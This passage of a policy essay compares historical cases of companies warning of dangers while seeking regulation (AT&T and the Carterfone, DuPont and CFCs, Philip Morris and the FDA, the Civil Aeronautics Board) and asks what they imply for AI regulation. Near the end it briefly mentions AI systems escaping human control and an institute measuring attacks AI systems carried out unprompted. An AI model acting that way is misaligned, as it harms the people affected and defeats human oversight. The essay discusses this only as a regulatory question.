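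AT&T changed its terms as little as it could, and the next dispute concerned the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone handset to a two-way radio. AT&T argued that it could be responsible for the network only if it had absolute control over every part. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rejected this argument in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). It found that the Carterfone did no harm, and it struck down AT&T's ban because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. AT&T could still propose technical standards.

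AT&T made customers who bought a competitor's equipment connect it through a protective device that AT&T supplied and charged them for. The Second Circuit's *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983) describes two Atlanta hotels with the same brand of switchboard. The hotel that leased its switchboard from AT&T did not need the device, but the one that bought directly from the manufacturer did. Litton, a competitor, said nobody else could sell home telephones because the device alone cost more than renting a telephone from AT&T.

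The warning had some basis. AT&T said in the same case that a National Academy of Sciences review had found that outside equipment could harm the network in several ways, and that the review on balance supported the protective device. By AT&T's account, the review also found that a certification system could work if a regulator ran it. History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* mentions a battery-powered answering machine that the FCC had assumed was harmless but that had a dangerous design fault.

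Actual harm was much harder to find. In April 1973, state regulators announced that they had studied 1,523 problems with customers' own equipment and concluded that the equipment had made telephone service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies' own. The state regulators had counted faults in customers' equipment without checking how often AT&T's telephones failed.

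In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, with 112 pages of procedures and technical requirements that any manufacturer could try to meet. Appeals and further rulings delayed its full effect until 1978. Litton, which had left the market in 1974, sued AT&T, and a jury found that AT&T had opposed certification in bad faith. In an internal report, apparently from 1971, AT&T had admitted that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm". The jury awarded Litton about $92 million, which antitrust law tripled to $277 million. AT&T blamed Litton's failure on weak products and a bribery scandal, but the appeals court upheld the verdict.

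AT&T's warning was therefore largely unfounded, and it protected the company from competition for about ten years after the Carterfone decision. The closest parallel in AI is a company that sells closed models warning about open-weight ones. An independent test of such a warning should include the company's closed models too, so that regulators don't repeat the mistake of 1973.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

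In the mid-1970s DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. But for the next twelve years it mostly resisted regulation, citing scientific uncertainty and the cost to the economy.

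*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) dates DuPont's change of position on CFC limits to 1986, the year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists calculated that if CFC production kept growing, it would destroy significant amounts of ozone in almost every scenario they tested. That September the company came out in favour of international limits.

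DuPont also had a commercial reason to want a rule. An American ban on most aerosol uses had left US manufacturers with too much capacity, and CFCs were no longer very profitable. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed a rule to create the market. In 1988 the head of the division that made CFCs spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market", according to Dialogue Earth.

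Patent data cast doubt on the common story that DuPont already had the substitutes and was only waiting for a law, although the company had patented a process for making the leading one in 1980. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, compared US patents that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes with patents on other industrial chemicals. There were few patents on the substitutes before countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The comparison suggests that the treaty raised their number by about 400 percent, or by 135 percent with a more cautious method. The increase built up over several years, whereas companies that had been hiding finished inventions would probably have filed for patents all at once.

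The treaty required CFC production to fall by half by about the end of the century. DuPont supported it, partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law. In 1987 the company was still telling Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation", according to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's case study. Aircraft measurements then linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole, and in March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

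DuPont earned less from the change than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes, which also damaged the ozone layer, though less than CFCs did. Electronics companies found ways to clean circuit boards without buying a new chemical from DuPont. Small producers that could not make the substitutes, especially those in developing countries, lost the most. The ozone layer has begun to heal, according to INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026). The treaty did enrich DuPont, but opposing it for that reason would have been a mistake.

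### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Researchers established the danger of smoking, despite resistance from tobacco companies, decades before Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power over tobacco in June 2009. In 2006 a federal judge found that Philip Morris and other cigarette makers had violated racketeering law. An appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009, concluding that the companies had known their statements were false and had intended to deceive, according to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009).

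Philip Morris fought FDA regulation all the way to the Supreme Court, but began to seek it in February 2000. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker, 2009), a law-review comment on an earlier version of the tobacco bill, describes how the company helped write legislation. Its chief lobbyist promised to do all he could to kill any bill that left out protection from damages under state law. The company also criticised two early bills in public while privately gathering support for them, to avoid seeming to dictate terms to Congress. A company's public opposition to an AI bill therefore does not prove that the bill would hurt it.

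Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the American cigarette market in 2009. Reynolds American had less than 30 percent and Lorillard about 10, according to CStore Decisions' *Big Tobacco May Benefit from FDA Ruling* (2009). Limits on advertising make it harder for a smaller brand to win smokers from Marlboro. The law also exempted products on sale by February 15, 2007 from the premarket approval that most newer products need. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the legislation "the most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades". Reynolds was not a neutral judge, but Glantz and his co-authors, who were critics of the industry, agreed that even a perfect law would help the market leader by preserving the status quo.

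How much Philip Morris gained is less clear. Its parent company, Altria, still reported about half the market ten years later. That is consistent with the law having frozen the market, but the share might have stayed the same without it. The law also did not keep out every new product. Electronic cigarettes spread quickly, and the FDA did not extend its tobacco rules to them until 2016.

The law also benefited the public. It let the FDA order lower nicotine levels, though not zero, and gave states back the power to restrict cigarette advertising. Health campaigners might have won a better law without Philip Morris's help, but the company's support does not show that this law was worse than no law.

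### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The Townhall column that accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture says that the Civil Aeronautics Board never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years. Trunk carriers were the large airlines that flew the main routes between American cities. The claim is correct. Stigler made the same point in a 1971 article, when the system was 33 years old, and it remained true until Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. A Senate subcommittee counted 79 applications from companies seeking to enter scheduled service between 1950 and 1974, and the Board granted none of them. The Board did license smaller airlines to serve minor routes after the Second World War.

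The airlines had supported the 1938 law that set up this system. They warned that without control over routes and fares, carriers would undercut each other until they failed, and the public would lose a reliable service. When Congress considered ending the system in the 1970s, most of the large airlines objected.

Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were a test of the warning, because the Board had no power over them. Their fares were around half those on interstate routes of similar length, and several of them did well. After 1978, the danger proved real for badly run airlines, and some established carriers went bankrupt. It was largely unfounded for passengers, since fares fell in real terms and many more people flew. Regulation had protected the trunk carriers from newcomers, but their profits were modest because they competed by offering more flights and better meals.

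None of this counts against air-safety rules. The Board wrote safety rules in its early years, but in 1958 Congress gave that job to a separate agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration. The California and Texas airlines had to obey federal safety rules and could still charge low fares. Congress kept those rules when it abolished the controls on routes and fares, and the rate of fatal accidents continued to fall. Better aircraft explain part of the decline, but the airlines evidently did not need protection from competition to fly safely.

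An applicant for a new route had to convince the Board that the "public convenience and necessity" required the service, and existing airlines could argue that it did not. A safety inspector judges only whether an airline can fly safely, not whether the country needs another airline. David Sacks's fear of a slow approval agency is most justified if Congress gives an AI regulator a test like the Board's. The FRONTIER Act calls for weighing benefits against catastrophic risk, which is a little like the Board's test because an established developer might argue that a large new rival's model adds few benefits when similar models already exist. Congress could rule out that argument by telling verifiers to ignore what competitors offer.

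### Comparing the cases

| | The companies gained | The companies did not gain |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger was real** | DuPont (less than it had hoped); Philip Morris (probably, but nobody knows how much) | No case |
| **The danger was unfounded or greatly exaggerated** | AT&T; the trunk airlines (protection more than profit) | No case |

The empty column is a serious gap. These cases are famous partly because somebody profited, and lawsuits and hearings then exposed the details. A company that lost money by warning of a danger, or that asked for a rule and never got it, would leave fewer records. Four chosen cases also cannot show how often self-interested warnings are true, so the even split in the table is not an estimate of that rate.

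Knowing only that AT&T and DuPont stood to gain would not have shown that AT&T was wrong about the network or that DuPont was, in the end, right about ozone. Companies also misled the public by playing danger down. The tobacco companies denied that smoking was harmful, and DuPont called for delay while the ozone layer was thinning. These cases give no reason to trust an industry's reassurances more than its warnings.

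People outside the companies eventually settled the facts with measurements, which were more reliable than expert opinion alone. Around 1980 the National Academy of Sciences predicted ozone losses of about 16 percent. A few years later, shortly before the ozone hole appeared, it predicted only 2 to 4 percent. The Academy had also favoured AT&T's protective device in its review of the telephone network, but the FCC later found the device unnecessary. Data on faults, readings from aircraft and fares in California did more to end the arguments.

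How much the companies profited depended heavily on how officials wrote the rules. AT&T's device and the FCC's registration programme were both meant to protect the network, but AT&T controlled the device, while any competent manufacturer could meet the programme's requirements. Congress took back part of DuPont's gain with a tax. The exemption for older products helped every established cigarette maker, and Congress could have made it expire. Supporters of an AI law who worry about regulatory capture can therefore revise it rather than abandon it.

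### How AI differs

AI has never caused the gravest harm that its developers warn about, so investigators have nothing to inspect. Doctors could count deaths from lung cancer, and the FCC could look at equipment that customers had already connected. The Supreme Court of California read the Carterfone decision to mean that a telephone company could ban a device only if the device had harmed the network or probably would, not merely because it might. That standard is sensible for telephones, because a company can disconnect a faulty one, but if it were applied to human extinction, it could block any precaution until it was too late. Yet without a standard like this, a company could justify almost any restriction on its rivals by describing a terrible possibility, as AT&T did.

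The ozone treaty is the closest precedent for regulating before a danger is proven, since governments agreed to it before scientists had confirmed what caused the Antarctic hole. But chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory and measure the gases in the air, and no theory of how an AI system would escape human control is as widely accepted. Regulators can measure smaller failures, as the UK AI Security Institute did with attacks that AI systems carried out without being asked. They can require that kind of proof for rules about hacking, even while the argument over extinction is unresolved.

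AI also changes much faster. The telephone dispute lasted ten years after the Carterfone decision, and the ozone dispute lasted fourteen years from the first scientific paper to DuPont's decision to stop production. AI developers replace their best models within months. In the telephone and tobacco cases, much of the most important evidence stayed in company files until lawsuits revealed it. AI developers hold similar evidence now, and an audit could uncover it sooner than a lawsuit would.

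Mistakes may also be harder to correct, since nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. A bad rule can last a long time too, as it did when the trunk airlines went forty years without a new competitor. Congress could reduce that risk by giving an AI law an expiry date, so its supporters would have to defend it again with new evidence.
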